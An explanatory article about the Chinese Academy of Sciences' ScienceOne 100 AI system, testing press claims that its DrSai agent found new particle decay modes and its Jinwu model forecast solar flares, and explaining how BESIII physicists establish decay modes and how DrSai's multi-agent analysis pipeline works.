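# The Chinese AI agents reported to have found new particle decay modes and forecast solar flares

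## The announcement and the system it describes

ScienceOne 100 is a family of artificial intelligence models for scientific research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the country's national research academy, released it in Beijing on 28 April 2026 under the Chinese name Panshi 100 (磐石100). It includes DrSai, which analyses data from a particle physics experiment, and Jinwu, which forecasts eruptions on the Sun. In the weeks around the release, the state-run newspaper Global Times credited DrSai with finding more than 11 previously unknown ways in which particles decay, and Jinwu with predicting every solar flare of the strongest class. The decay claim is hard to reconcile with a statement by a leader of DrSai, who said on 17 May 2026 that its first physics results were still to come.

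A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce and analyse language. On its own, it can only return text. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps, calls software tools and responds to the results. If asked to plot a measurement, for example, an agent can write the code, run it and, if it fails, read the error message and try again.

Most particles that physicists make in colliders are unstable and turn into lighter ones almost at once. A decay mode is one particular set of particles that an unstable particle can turn into, so identifying a mode means naming both the parent particle and its products. A particle may have many decay modes, some common and some extremely rare. In 2026, physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, found evidence of a very rare one, in which a particle containing a beauty quark turns into two muons, which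 are heavier relatives of the electron. This happens to about one such particle in ten billion, and physicists had looked for it since 1984, according to ETV Bharat's *Physicists Spot Rarest Particle Decay Ever Seen* (2026).

A solar flare is an explosion on the Sun that gives off an intense burst of radiation. Forecasters grade flares by peak X-ray brightness as A, B, C, M or X, with each class starting at ten times the threshold of the one before. The X class starts at 10⁻⁴ watts per square metre and has no upper limit. The number after the letter multiplies the threshold, so an X8.3 flare peaks at 8.3 × 10⁻⁴. Dobrijevic reported in *Sun unleashes extraordinary solar flare barrage* (2026) that an X8.3 flare on 1 February, the strongest of 2026 up to then, disrupted shortwave radio over parts of the South Pacific. Within about a day the Sun also produced two more X-class flares and at least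 18 of class M.

### The claims in Chinese and in English

The Chinese edition of Global Times published a fuller version of the two claims on 29 April, the day after the launch, in Li Xundian's *中国科学院发布“磐石100”模型体系* ("Chinese Academy of Sciences releases 'Panshi 100' model system", 2026). Li described DrSai as the world's first agent for analysing particle physics experiments and reported that it had already found more than 11 new decay modes at the Beijing Spectrometer III (BESIII), a detector that records collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons. Li also reported that Jinwu had a true skill statistic (TSS, a forecast score that takes account of false alarms as well as hits) of 0.95 and a capture rate of 100 percent for X-class flares.

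The English edition followed in May with Global Times' *China's latest AI scientific model highlights unique open-source ecosystem* (2026). The article quotes a report of 11 May, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted the article on 19 May, so it must have been published between those dates. Global Times reported in the first paragraph that "an AI scientific agent" in Beijing found the decay modes and that "another AI scientific agent" in the same system forecast the flares. It left out the names DrSai and Jinwu, the name of the experiment, and the TSS, and added that research teams would traditionally need years to make such discoveries.

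Leaving out the TSS matters because a capture rate counts only the flares that happened. A forecaster who predicted an X-class flare every day would also capture 100 percent of them. The Chinese version includes the TSS, which accounts for false alarms, but the English version gives no such figure.

The Chinese phrase for the decay claim, 超11个新粒子衰变模式, is also less clear than its translation. It literally means "more than 11 new particle decay modes", and "new" can describe either the modes or the particles. Experiments like BESIII regularly find new decay modes of known particles, but decays of more than 11 new particles would be far bigger news. Global Times chose the more modest reading, "previously unknown particle decay modes", which is surely the more plausible one. The count is still odd, because decay modes can be counted exactly, and "more than 11" leaves it unclear whether the figure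 is 12 or includes unconfirmed candidates.

Neither edition lists the modes, names a parent particle or cites a paper, so the Global Times wording gives a physicist nothing to look up. Two of BESIII's own notices, on a Chinese Academy of Sciences page about its large research facilities, give enough detail for a physicist to start checking the results immediately. One reports new decay modes of the Ds, a particle made of a charm quark and a strange antiquark, and specifies the type of particles produced. The other, on a test of quantum theory, cites the volume and article number in *Nature Communications* and the size of the data sample, about 10.09 billion J/ψ particles.

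It is also unclear who made the claims. Li introduced the list of results with the stock phrase 据介绍, roughly "according to the briefing", and named no source for the decay modes or the flare scores. Li interviewed two researchers, Zhang Jiajun and Zeng Dajun, both from the CAS Institute of Automation, which leads the work on the system's underlying general model. They are not the particle physicists or solar astronomers who would have had to establish the results.

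Other reports from the launch were more restrained. Global Times' English edition ran its own story on 28 April, *Chinese institute unveils large model system integrating astronomy, medical research scenarios*, based on a press release from the Institute of Automation. It mentioned automated flare forecasting but gave no performance figures, and it did not mention decay modes. Zeng told the paper that the astronomy models "are expected to" deliver real-time warnings. In a state television report the same day, *“磐石100”模型体系发布*, Shuai and Chu (2026) also described real-time astronomical warning as a hope for the future, noting that most astronomical observation had so far been used for analysis after the event. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Unveils AI Model System for Scientific Research* (2026) listed the system's typical applications, from railway aerodynamics to marine forecasting,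 but did not include particle discoveries.

The most telling of these reports is China Daily's *China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research* (Li Menghan, 2026), because it quotes a particle physicist, Liu Beijiang of the Institute of High Energy Physics. Liu, who also appears in Xinhua's photographs of the launch, said that 16 years of BESIII data and the complexity of the research had made analyses long, and that an "intelligent brain" could now automate parts of the work, reduce repetitive tasks and improve efficiency. Liu claims no new decay modes in the article. This omission proves little by itself, since a short newspaper piece leaves out a great deal, but more than 11 discoveries would have been the obvious thing to mention.

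Of five reports from 28 and 29 April, only Li Xundian's contains the numbers. The later English coverage does not add a second source. Sputnik's *China’s New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* (2026) repeats the Global Times text almost word for word. Zhao Guangli's *“磐石”1周年* (2026), a long first-anniversary article published in China Science Daily in July, includes neither the decay modes nor the flare score. It mentions progress in high-energy physics in general terms, and its main astronomy example is an agent that classifies the spectra of stars and other objects.

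The English translation also made some forecasts firmer. In Chinese, Zhang told Li Xundian that one scientist with ScienceOne 100 might in future do what now takes 10 or 100 scientists. In the English edition, that scientist "will be able to" do the work of dozens or even hundreds.

### How ScienceOne 100 is put together

The designers describe the system as a tree. The root is a general scientific model, ScienceOne 1.5 PRO. Eight models for particular disciplines form the trunk, and more than 100 models for narrow research tasks are the branches and leaves. DrSai and Jinwu belong to the trunk. Xinhua gives the eight fields as mathematics, physics, materials science, astronomy, environmental science, aerospace, geosciences and biology. Li Xundian reported results for a named model in each:

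| Model | Field | Result reported at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| DrSai (赛博士) | Particle physics | More than 11 new decay modes at BESIII |
| Dayan Zhizheng (大衍智证) | Mathematics | Over 260,000 combinatorial identities |
| Jinwu (金乌) | Astronomy | TSS of 0.95; 100 percent of X-class flares caught |
| Zhurong (祝融) | Materials | Development time cut from years to days |
| Linkong (临空) | Near space | Work on leaking balloons and reusable platforms |
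| Kunyuan (坤元) | Geosciences | Landform map of the Qinghai–Tibet Plateau; estimate of inorganic carbon in the world's soils |
| Yuheng (禹衡) | Environment | Carbon accounting system with 208 terabytes of data |
| Digital Cell (数字细胞) | Biology | Three new drug targets in 30 days, confirmed by experiment |

The entries differ widely in kind. A map is a finished product, while "years to days" is a comparison with no stated baseline. Li added that experiments had confirmed the drug targets but made no such remark about the decay modes, although confirmation is most of the work in particle physics.

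The labels are also loose. Li Menghan called all eight discipline models large language models, whereas Li Xundian called DrSai an agent, which is a language model plus the software around it. The distinction matters for credit because, if an agent finds a signal by running a well-tested physics program, the agent has organised the search but the physics in it may be decades old. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Develop AI Model to Predict Stellar Flares* (2025) announced a model similar to Jinwu called FLARE, which also came out of the ScienceOne platform but forecasts flares on other stars.

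According to Li Xundian, ScienceOne 1.5 PRO, the root of the tree, has three main abilities. It can reason about scientific problems and operate research software. It can read and draw scientific images. It also has special components for three types of data that ordinary language models handle poorly: waves, such as gravitational-wave signals; spectra, which reveal what a material is made of; and fields, such as the air pressure at every point around a moving train.

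The model's reasoning ability comes from 6.5 million training examples. Li called them high-quality scientific reasoning data, while Shuai and Chu described them as research data from the academy's library, its computing centre and other units. According to Li, the model can make more than 150 tool calls in sequence and draw on over 300 research skills, so it can go from collecting data to writing a report on a single instruction.

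Long sequences are hard because errors compound. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the agent cannot repair a mistake, a run of 150 steps succeeds only about 22 percent of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). To succeed in nine runs out of ten, the agent would need an error rate below one in a thousand per step or a reliable way to notice and correct errors. Li wrote that the model handles such sequences "stably" but gave no success rate. That rate is the important number for a physics analysis, because a mistake in step 40 may still lead to a presentable plot in step 150.

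CAS offers three services built on the model. Xinhua calls them literature compass, which reads papers and drafts reviews; innovation evaluation, which looks for promising research questions; and agent factory, which is for building agents with more than 2,000 research tools. At launch, more than 50 CAS institutes were using the system in over 100 research settings. Zeng told Li Menghan that the literature assistant was the most popular function, so much of that use probably has little to do with discovery.

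The system grew out of ScienceOne, a model CAS presented in July 2025. Twelve institutes developed it, including the Institute of High Energy Physics, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Unveils the ScienceOne AI Model to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2025). They took existing Chinese open models, trained them further on scientific material, and connected them to over 300 computing tools, including outside systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The academy credited ScienceOne with making particle simulation more efficient at the Beijing Electron–Positron Collider, which produces the collisions that BESIII studies. The academy's project slides from August 2025 list "discover new particles and decay modes" among the intended uses in physics. Eight months later, Global Times reported that the system had found new decay modes.

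The same slides allow a rough estimate of how much the extra scientific training added. On the team's average of science benchmarks, the Lite, Pro and Ultra sizes of the model scored 65.18, 68.91 and 72.26. Two smaller open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, scored 56.70 and 63.91, and a version of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese open model, scored 71.06. ScienceOne's downloadable models also come in three sizes. Those with 8 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are built on Qwen3, and the one with 671 billion is built on DeepSeek-R1. If Lite, Pro and Ultra match these sizes in order, the scientific training added about 8 points to the smallest model, 5 to the middle one and 1 to the largest. Nearly all of Ultra's score would then come from the DeepSeek model it was built on.

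CAS later launched version 2.0 of the foundation model in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, under the English name ScienceOne Omni, as Xinhua reported in *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026). Zhao reports that it has 8 million reasoning examples covering more than 200 research tasks, and over 8,000 tools and skills. Its users include about 50 institutes inside the academy and more than 30 organisations outside it, including universities and state-owned companies. The claims made in April and May concern the older version, 1.5 PRO.

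### What outsiders can download

Global Times added a claim in its English article that Li Xundian had not made, that ScienceOne 100 "has been opened and shared with researchers globally". The article ends more cautiously, placing the wider benefit to other countries "in the foreseeable future", through mechanisms for open sharing. Zeng told Li Menghan that the system "promotes open sharing of data, models and algorithms", which describes an aim as much as an existing practice.

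The ScienceOne team publishes models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. In autumn 2025 it had four there, all general language models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The download for the middle size, *S1-Base-32B*, is 65.5 gigabytes and contains the complete weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and share the files, including for profit.

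More models followed in 2026. Featherless' *S1-VL-32B* (2026), a page on a commercial hosting service, presents a March model that interprets scientific charts and microscope images. Featherless' *S1-DeepResearch-32B* (2026) covers an April model for long research tasks with many tool calls, close in purpose to the 150-step sequences that Li Xundian described. In June, ScienceOne released *S1-Omni-Image*, which draws and edits scientific figures, along with its weights and the code to run it.

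It is uncertain whether 1.5 PRO itself is among the downloads. The model card *S1-Base-1.5-32B-128K* describes an open 1.5-generation model with 32 billion parameters, the size that "Pro" seems to have meant in 2025. But its title does not include "PRO", and the launch reports gave no parameter count for 1.5 PRO. The open model could be 1.5 PRO or a smaller related model.

The team has not released most of the training data. It used about 314,000 examples for S1-Omni-Image and released 10,000 of them. The page for *S1-Omni*, a July 2026 paper whose name matches version 2.0, links to one model and a sample of 10,000 examples. Outsiders can run these models and train them further, but they cannot rebuild them or check what was in the training data.

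These releases are all general models for reading, reasoning and drawing, and do not include DrSai or Jinwu. The 2025 slides include a promise to give researchers an open programming interface for calling the models, agents and tools on the academy's computers. Zhao reports that the project is also spreading abroad through UNESCO and an alliance of science organisations from countries in China's Belt and Road programme. Such access may be useful to a laboratory that wants to try the software, but it would not allow anyone to test the two claims. An outsider would need the list of decay modes and the BESIII analyses behind them to test the first claim, and at least a dated record of Jinwu's forecasts, including the days on which it predicted a flare and none came, to test the second.

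## How physicists establish a new decay mode at the Beijing Spectrometer

At certain beam energies, electrons and positrons colliding inside BESIII annihilate into a J/ψ or a ψ(2S). Both particles consist of a charm quark bound to a charm antiquark. The ψ(2S) is heavier, and most papers write it as ψ(3686), after its mass. More than 600 researchers from 86 institutions work on the experiment, according to Peking University (2025).

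Physicists at the Beijing Spectrometer have collected about 10.09 billion J/ψ and 2.71 billion ψ(2S) particles. The J/ψ sample is roughly a hundred million times larger than the one Samuel Ting's group used to discover the particle in 1974, according to the review *New data analysis methods at the Beijing Spectrometer Ⅲ*. If one J/ψ in a million decays in a particular way, that decay has happened about 10,000 times inside the detector, but it is difficult to pick those events out of the 10 billion.

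A paper from July 2026 shows how physicists do it. Ablikim, Achasov and colleagues (2026), in *Observation and branching fraction measurements of J/ψ → pp̄K⁰SK⁰S and ψ(3686) → pp̄K⁰SK⁰S*, reported two new decay modes, in which a J/ψ or a ψ(2S) turns into a proton, an antiproton and two K⁰S. The K⁰S is a short-lived neutral particle about half as heavy as a proton. (BESIII lists its authors alphabetically, which is why Ablikim's name comes first on so many of its papers.)

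### From collisions to candidates

The detector has several layers around the collision point. Charged particles leave trails in a gas-filled chamber, where a magnetic field bends their paths, and the curvature gives their momentum. A layer of plastic scintillator times their flight to better than a tenth of a nanosecond. Further out, crystals absorb photons and measure their energy. Reconstruction software turns these signals into a list of tracks and photons for each collision.

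A K⁰S has no charge, so it leaves no track. It flies a short distance and then usually splits into two charged pions, light particles that do leave tracks. Physicists therefore look for pairs of tracks that start a little away from the collision point. To reconstruct the whole decay, they need six tracks, left by the proton, the antiproton and four pions.

Many other decays also leave six tracks, so the next step is event selection. Ablikim and colleagues identified protons by their flight time and energy loss, which separate heavy particles from light ones of the same momentum. The collider fixes the total energy and momentum of each collision, and the products of a complete decay must have the same totals. The team fitted each event to these totals and kept those with a misfit score, χ², below 100. They also removed events in which a proton and a pion together had the mass of a Λ, a particle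 whose decay can leave the same tracks.

The team chose the limit of 100 by maximising s/√(s + b), where s and b are the expected numbers of signal and background events, both estimated with simulated data. Using simulated data matters because adjusting the cuts on real data until a peak appears can produce a false signal from noise.

The team simulated about 10 billion J/ψ decays, including all the known modes and some estimated ones, to see which backgrounds survived the cuts. It also simulated 500,000 signal decays for each parent particle to estimate the efficiency, which is the share of real signal decays the cuts would keep. The efficiency was 5.88 percent for the J/ψ and 14.41 percent for the ψ(2S). The J/ψ decay leaves its products with less kinetic energy, so they are slower and probably harder to detect. The team also reweighted the simulated decays to match the real ones.

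Electrons and positrons can also produce the same six tracks without making a J/ψ or ψ(2S) first. To measure this background, the team applied the same selection to data taken at energies slightly below those that produce each particle. They found no such events below the J/ψ energy and five below the ψ(2S) energy. Those five correspond to about 47 in the much larger ψ(2S) sample, so the team subtracted 47 from its count of 783.

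### From a peak to a branching fraction

Some of the surviving candidates are still chance combinations. To separate these out, physicists calculate the combined mass of each pion pair. Pairs from a real K⁰S cluster at the K⁰S mass, while random pairs spread out smoothly. Ablikim and colleagues fitted the masses with a narrow peak on top of a straight line. They fitted both pairs at once because an event with only one real K⁰S is background. The fit gave 4,547 signal events for the J/ψ.

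The branching fraction B, the share of parent particles that decay in this way, follows from a short formula:

B = N_sig / (N_parent × ε × B_sub)

N_sig is the number of signal events, N_parent is the number of parent particles and ε is the efficiency. B_sub is the combined probability of the other decays in the chain. Here each of the two K⁰S mesons must decay into two charged pions, which happens 69.2 percent of the time, so B_sub is 0.692², or about 0.479.

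The formula also works in reverse, to predict how many events an analysis should find. Take 107.7 million ψ(2S), about a twenty-fifth of today's sample. Some 34.7 percent of them turn into a J/ψ and two charged pions, which gives about 37.4 million J/ψ. Suppose the J/ψ then decays to a proton and an antiproton, with a branching fraction of 0.00212, and the efficiency is 40 percent, a figure chosen for illustration. The expected number is

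107,700,000 × 0.347 × 0.00212 × 0.40 ≈ 31,700 events.

An error in any factor makes the branching fraction wrong. If the true efficiency were 36 percent and the physicists used 40 percent, their branching fraction would be 10 percent too low, even if the peak looked clean.

Ablikim and colleagues obtained these values for their two modes:

| | J/ψ | ψ(2S) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent particles | 10.087 billion | 2.712 billion |
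| Signal events after subtraction | 4,547 | 736 |
| Efficiency | 5.88% | 14.41% |
| Branching fraction | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Systematic uncertainty | 5.6% | 8.6% |

The last row covers errors that more data would not automatically remove. To estimate them, the team varied the assumptions one at a time and compared simulation with well-understood decays. For the J/ψ mode, K⁰S reconstruction contributed 3.0 percent, the choice of fit 2.5 percent, and proton tracking and identification 2.0 percent each. The team added the squares of all the contributions and took the square root. The statistical uncertainty was a little over 1 percent, so the quality of the J/ψ measurement depends largely on how carefully the team did these checks.

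A decay mode's branching fraction is often more interesting than its existence. A simple calculation from the theory of the strong force predicts that the ψ(2S) decays into a given set of light particles about 12.7 percent as often as the J/ψ does. For this mode, the ratio was 24.6 percent, 4.6 standard deviations above the prediction. Physicists have known of such violations since 1984, and no model explains them all.

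### How strong a signal has to be

Physicists give the strength of a signal in standard deviations, written σ. The number expresses how unlikely it is that background alone would produce a signal at least as strong. By custom, 3σ counts as evidence and 5σ as an observation. For a simple count of s signal events over an expected background of b, the likelihood formula for the significance Z is

Z = √(2[(s + b) ln(1 + s/b) − s])

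With 50 signal events on a background of 100, this gives about 4.7σ. A common shortcut, s/√b, gives exactly 5.0σ, which would be enough to claim an observation from the same data. Both formulas assume the background is known perfectly. If the estimate of 100 were uncertain by 10, an extended version of the first formula would give only about 3.2σ. In a real analysis, physicists usually fit the data with and without the signal and calculate the significance from how much the signal improves the fit.

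A high significance threshold matters most when someone searches in many places. Suppose a program scans 1,000 decay channels that contain no signal. In each channel, the background has a probability of about 0.00135 of fluctuating upward by 3σ or more, so the scan should produce about 1.4 false signals at that threshold, with a 74 percent chance of at least one. At 5σ the expected number falls to about 0.0003. A scan would need roughly 8,000 empty channels to produce eleven false signals at 3σ, but fewer than 500 at 2σ. Trying several selections in each channel and keeping the best one makes false signals more likely, because the background can fluctuate upward in any of them.

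Readers need to know how many channels a search covered, including those where it found no signal. BESIII publishes many of its null results. *Search for the charmonium weak decays J/ψ → Ds⁻ρ⁺ + c.c. and J/ψ → Ds⁻π⁺ + c.c.* (2025) lists at least a dozen results from searches for rare decays of the J/ψ and ψ(2S), all of them upper limits. *Search for the rare decay η′ → 3γ* (2026) reports no significant signal in 10 billion J/ψ events, but lowers the previous limit on the decay by more than a factor of four.

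Chance alone would very rarely produce a 5σ peak, but such a peak can still come from another decay that produces one in the same place, or have a different cause from the one it suggests. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *BESIII Experiment Observes Threshold Enhancement Effect in Dipion System* (April 2026) described a clear peak in the combined mass of two pions. The team concluded that the peak, which looked like a new particle, probably came from the structure of the ψ(2S) and the way it decays.

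### One paper, two standards of proof

*Measurements of branching fractions of Λc⁺ → Σ⁰K⁰Sπ⁺ and Λc⁺ → Σ⁰K⁰SK⁺* (2026) reports results above and below the 5σ threshold for decays of the Λc⁺, a heavier relative of the proton that contains a charm quark. The two decay modes differ only in their last product, a pion or a kaon. The collaboration used data taken at 13 energies, containing about 963,000 pairs of Λc⁺ and its antiparticle.

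Both modes include a Σ⁰, which emits a low-energy photon as it decays, so the team needed rules for selecting photons as well as tracks. They accepted a signal in the crystals as a possible photon only if it had enough energy, arrived within 700 nanoseconds of the start of the event and lay at least 10 degrees from any charged track.

The pion mode had about 28 events and a significance of 5.9σ, which the collaboration called a first observation. The kaon mode had about 8 events and a significance of 3.7σ. The collaboration called this result evidence and gave an upper limit of 0.123 percent on the branching fraction, along with a measured value of 0.035 percent.

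The fit gave 28.2 signal events with an uncertainty of 7.2, a ratio of about four, but the significance is 5.9σ. They differ because the 7.2 is the uncertainty on the size of the signal, while the significance measures how rarely background alone would imitate it. When there is little background, a small and poorly measured signal can still be very unlikely to be a fluke.

The more serious background came from another Λc⁺ decay, into a Σ⁰ and three pions. Two of those pions can happen to have the combined mass of a K⁰S. Because these events come from a real Λc⁺, they form a peak exactly where the signal should be. The team fixed the number of these events using earlier measurements of that decay. The uncertainty on this correction, 5.0 percent, was the largest part of the 7.0 percent total systematic uncertainty.

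This paper adds one new decay mode by the usual standard. A looser standard would give two, or three if it included the team's 2.9σ hint that part of the first decay passes through an intermediate particle, the K*⁺.

### A first observation with a neural network

AI had helped find a new decay mode at BESIII before the DrSai announcement. In *Observation of a rare beta decay of the charmed baryon* (2024), the collaboration reported that a Λc⁺ can decay into a neutron, a positron and a neutrino. The result appeared in *Nature Communications* on 15 January 2025.

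Theorists were almost certain that this decay existed, but it is very hard to detect. The tracking chamber detects neither the neutron nor the neutrino. A similar decay, about ten times as common, produces a Λ instead of the neutron, and the Λ can then decay into a neutron and two photons. The only useful difference between the two decays is a subtle difference in the pattern of energy left in the crystals, so ordinary selection cuts could hardly separate them.

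The team used a graph neural network, a program that learns patterns in sets of connected points. Each point represented a burst of energy in the crystals, described by its position, size, shape and timing. The network estimated whether the whole pattern came from the signal or the background.

The team trained the network on real J/ψ decays in which the other products show whether a neutron or a Λ is present. Simulated data would have trained it poorly, because physicists do not understand well how neutrons of this energy behave in the crystals. The real decays provided about 3.5 million examples, more than 99 percent of them correctly labelled. The team held back a tenth for evaluation, then tested its corrections on different J/ψ decays, in case the network had learned something specific to the training set.

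Λc⁺ particles at these energies come in pairs, so the physicists first reconstructed one member of each pair and then searched for the rare decay in the other. Starting from 105,506 reconstructed partners, they found 134 signal events and 131 of the antimatter version, for a total of 265. With an efficiency of about 70 percent, the branching fraction is 265 / (105,506 × 0.70), or about 0.36 percent. The significance was above 10σ. As a check, the team used the same fit to measure the more common decay, and the result agreed with earlier work.

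The network made this observation possible, but it performed one step in an analysis that people designed. Peking University credits two of its doctoral students with most of the data analysis and writing. The review of BESIII's methods describes machine learning as an established tool for simulation, tracking, particle identification and event selection. An agent such as DrSai would also organise the steps of the analysis itself.

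### Review inside the collaboration

After the fit is finished, the analysis must still pass several reviews within BESIII. According to BESIII's *Author Page*, the authors first present their work to a specialist group and write a memo detailed enough for other members to reproduce it. After a wider meeting, a referee committee questions the analysis and then the draft paper. The whole collaboration reviews the draft next, followed by the publication committee and the spokespersons, before it goes to a journal, which has its own referees. Even a preliminary result needs approval from the referee committee, the physics coordinator and the spokespersons before anyone shows it at a conference.

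Establishing a new decay mode takes time. On the public list BESIII uses to track its papers, an analysis of several new J/ψ decays took nine months, which is fairly quick. It entered the system in March 2025, went to the whole collaboration in July and to a journal in October, and was published in December. Another analysis, of decays into two Σ particles and an η, entered in January 2024 and became a public paper only in October 2026.

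Reviewers are also in short supply. Ma Hailong (2024), in *Tips for (BESIII) analysis, writing and review*, told colleagues that the collaboration was starting more than 120 analyses a year, which required over 360 referee assignments. The number of analyses had doubled while the number of senior referees kept falling, so the coordinators had to rely on younger and younger members. If an agent made analysis much faster, the queue for review would probably grow.

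### How common first observations are

The collaboration's public list has 98 papers submitted between 31 January and 30 December 2025. First observations appeared regularly among them, though many papers covered other subjects, such as more precise measurements or searches for forbidden decays.

Eight papers from July to October 2026 show roughly how often new modes are reported. Ablikim and colleagues reported the two modes in July. *Observation of the χcJ decays into pK⁻Λ̄η + c.c.* (2026) reported three more that month, and *First measurements of the branching fractions of J/ψ and ψ(3686) → Σ⁰Σ̄⁰η* (2026) reported another two in August.

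In October, a busier month, the collaboration reported three modes in *Measurements of the branching fractions of χcJ → Σ⁰Σ̄⁰η* (2026) and another three in *Observation of χcJ → ΛK⁰SΞ̄⁰ + c.c. and improved measurements of χcJ → ΛK⁻Ξ̄⁺ + c.c.* (Ablikim, 2026). *First measurement of ψ(3686) → p̄K⁺Σ*(1385)⁰ + c.c. and ψ(3686) → p̄K*(892)⁰Σ⁺ + c.c.* (2026) added two, and *First observation of the electromagnetic Dalitz decay ψ(3686) → μ⁺μ⁻η′* (2026) and *Improved measurement of ψ(3686) → π⁺π⁻η* (2026) added one each.

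That makes at least 17 new modes in four months, ten of them in October. *Observation of the electromagnetic Dalitz decay J/ψ → μ⁺μ⁻η* (2026) followed in November.

The total depends partly on how one counts. The symbol χcJ stands for three related particles, χc0, χc1 and χc2, so a single analysis of one set of products can yield three modes. Nine of the 17 modes come from three such papers. Physicists can also add a mode by identifying an intermediate particle in a known decay. They already knew that the ψ(2S) could decay to π⁺, π⁻ and η, and the new result, at 35.7σ, was that some of these decays pass through a particle called the a₂(1320). Eleven new modes could therefore come from eleven separate analyses or only four.

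The known decay modes of the Λc⁺ account for only about 70 percent of its decays, so physicists can be sure that more modes exist. New particles are much harder to find. In the October paper reporting two new ψ(2S) modes, the collaboration also searched for two possible five-quark particles and found no significant sign of either.

A first observation is therefore a real result, but not necessarily an important one. Ma complained that some authors had submitted first observations to a leading journal and claimed, without good grounds, that they were extremely important for theory. At its late-2026 pace, the whole collaboration would produce eleven new modes in less than three months. Eleven from a single agent would be far more impressive, if it had done most of the analysis itself and the results had passed the same review.

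## How DrSai turns a request into a data analysis

A physicist starts DrSai by describing a measurement in ordinary language. The software then simulates the decay, selects candidate events, fits a peak and calculates a branching fraction. BESIII physicists otherwise code these steps by hand. The paper *DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's second version in enough detail to follow one request from start to finish, and includes the standing instructions for each agent.

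The DrSai paper's worked example is ψ(2S) → π⁺π⁻J/ψ, followed by J/ψ → e⁺e⁻. The aim is to measure how often a J/ψ decays into an electron and a positron. BESIII can produce the J/ψ directly, but beam electrons and positrons also bounce off each other, and those events look much like the signal. Starting from the heavier ψ(2S) largely avoids this problem, because the two pions it emits show that a J/ψ was produced. The detector should record four tracks, two from slow pions and two from an electron and a positron whose combined mass is that of the J/ψ.

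In a January talk, *LLM-based human-AI collaboration for HEP*, Ke Li (2026) showed a user's prompt for the nearly identical decay into muons. The user names the decay and the collision energy, asks for 10,000 simulated events and a plot of the J/ψ mass, and ends with "Plan first, then execute."

### Six agents and a fixed plan

Each agent in the second version is a language model with its own instructions and, in some cases, its own tools:

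| Agent | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's message and the whole conversation | A direct answer, or the choice of the next agent |
| Planner | The request | A table of steps |
| Coder | One step and the details it needs | A card of settings, or code |
| Tester | A card or a block of code | Programs, plots, fit results and error messages |
| Calculator | The signal count, efficiency and other inputs | A branching fraction with uncertainties, or code to compute it |
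| Reflector | A task and its reported outcome | A verdict on whether the outcome meets the task |

The Host handles every message first. Its instructions allow it only to answer directly or consult one other agent at a time. They also tell it to check the physics of the request, for example whether the decay conserves electric charge and whether the collision energy is high enough. The developers put fixed keywords, called anchor words, into the agents' descriptions to help the Host pick the right agent.

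The Host keeps the whole conversation, while the other agents get only what they need for their current step, plus shared facts such as file paths. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, and the logs of a long analysis would soon exceed that limit.

For the example request, the Host calls the Planner, which returns twelve steps:

1. Fill in a card of settings for selecting events.
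2. Turn that card into an analysis program.
3. Fill in a card for the simulation, reconstruction and analysis jobs.
4. Generate the job scripts and submit them.
5. List the variables in the output files.
6. Fill in a card for a plot.
7. Draw the plot.
8. Fill in a card for a fit.
9. Run the fit.
10. Write code to calculate the branching fraction.
11. Run that code.
12. Summarise the work in at most 300 words.

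If a request mentions measuring a branching fraction or a cross-section (a measure of how often a collision produces a given result), the Planner is instructed to ignore the details and fill in this template. It must copy even an impossible decay, such as J/ψ → μ⁺μ⁺, unchanged, so the Host has to catch such mistakes beforehand.

A fixed plan is sensible for measuring branching fractions, since the order of the work hardly varies, but it is poorly suited to discovery. None of the twelve steps calculates a statistical significance, and step 8 specifies a fit to simulated data. In this form, DrSai could measure a decay that a physicist had already named, in a sample where the true answer was known.

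### Cards instead of code

Steps 1 and 2 contain the main design choice. BESIII physicists process their data with the BESIII Offline Software System (BOSS), a large collection of C++ programs. The collaboration keeps some of this code private, so the training data of language models probably contains little of it, and the models write BOSS code badly.

DrSai's developers therefore wrote the C++ code themselves, as templates with blanks to be filled in. The Coder writes only a card, a short list of named settings in the JSON text format. For the example decay, the card specifies the decay chain, the number of particles of each type and the criteria for accepting them. The Tester then calls a mapping program that inserts these values into the template to produce a complete analysis program.

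According to Ke Li, this cuts the code the model has to generate by more than a factor of ten. It also prevents the Coder from calling BOSS functions that do not exist, because the Coder does not write those calls itself. The Coder can still choose the wrong particle or set too loose a limit. When the team switched the mapping off, no analysis program worked.

DrSai can handle only decays that its templates allow for. If the J/ψ also produces a π⁺π⁻ pair when it decays, the event contains four pions, and the system cannot reliably tell which two came directly from the ψ(2S). The main test excluded such decays for this reason.

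DrSai must identify which particles the user means before it can fill in a card. Physicists write the ψ(2S) as ψ(3686), ψ′, psi(2S) or "psip". Official particle catalogues leave out many informal spellings, so the team built a database that links each variant to the identification number used in simulation programs. The J/ψ, for example, is number 443. With this number, the software can look up the particle's properties and name it consistently in every later step.

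The Coder also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages in a document store and adds them to the model's prompt. DrSai's store holds BESIII material that a general language model would lack.

### Waiting for the computing cluster

The card in step 3 describes the jobs that simulate collisions, reconstruct the tracks and apply the new selection. DrSai submits jobs for real data and for the two usual kinds of simulated data, one with all known decays and one with only the signal decay.

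The Planner's template defaults to 100 simulated signal events. If the true efficiency is 40 percent, a sample of that size measures it with a relative uncertainty of about 12 percent. The 10,000 events in Li's prompt would reduce that to 1.2 percent. A user who forgets to specify the number gets a result that looks complete but is far too imprecise for a serious measurement.

The Tester sends the jobs to HTCondor, a program that queues work on a computing cluster. The jobs typically take a few hours, so the Tester goes into a "sleep mode" while a daemon, a program that runs in the background, checks on them. The daemon adjusts how often it checks and restarts the agents when the results are ready. It also stores the messages, so the user can close the web page and return later, or type "continue" to start the next step.

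In step 5, the Tester lists the names of all the variables in the output files. The Coder must use those exact names when it sets up the plot and the fit, because an invented name, even a plausible one, would make the program fail.

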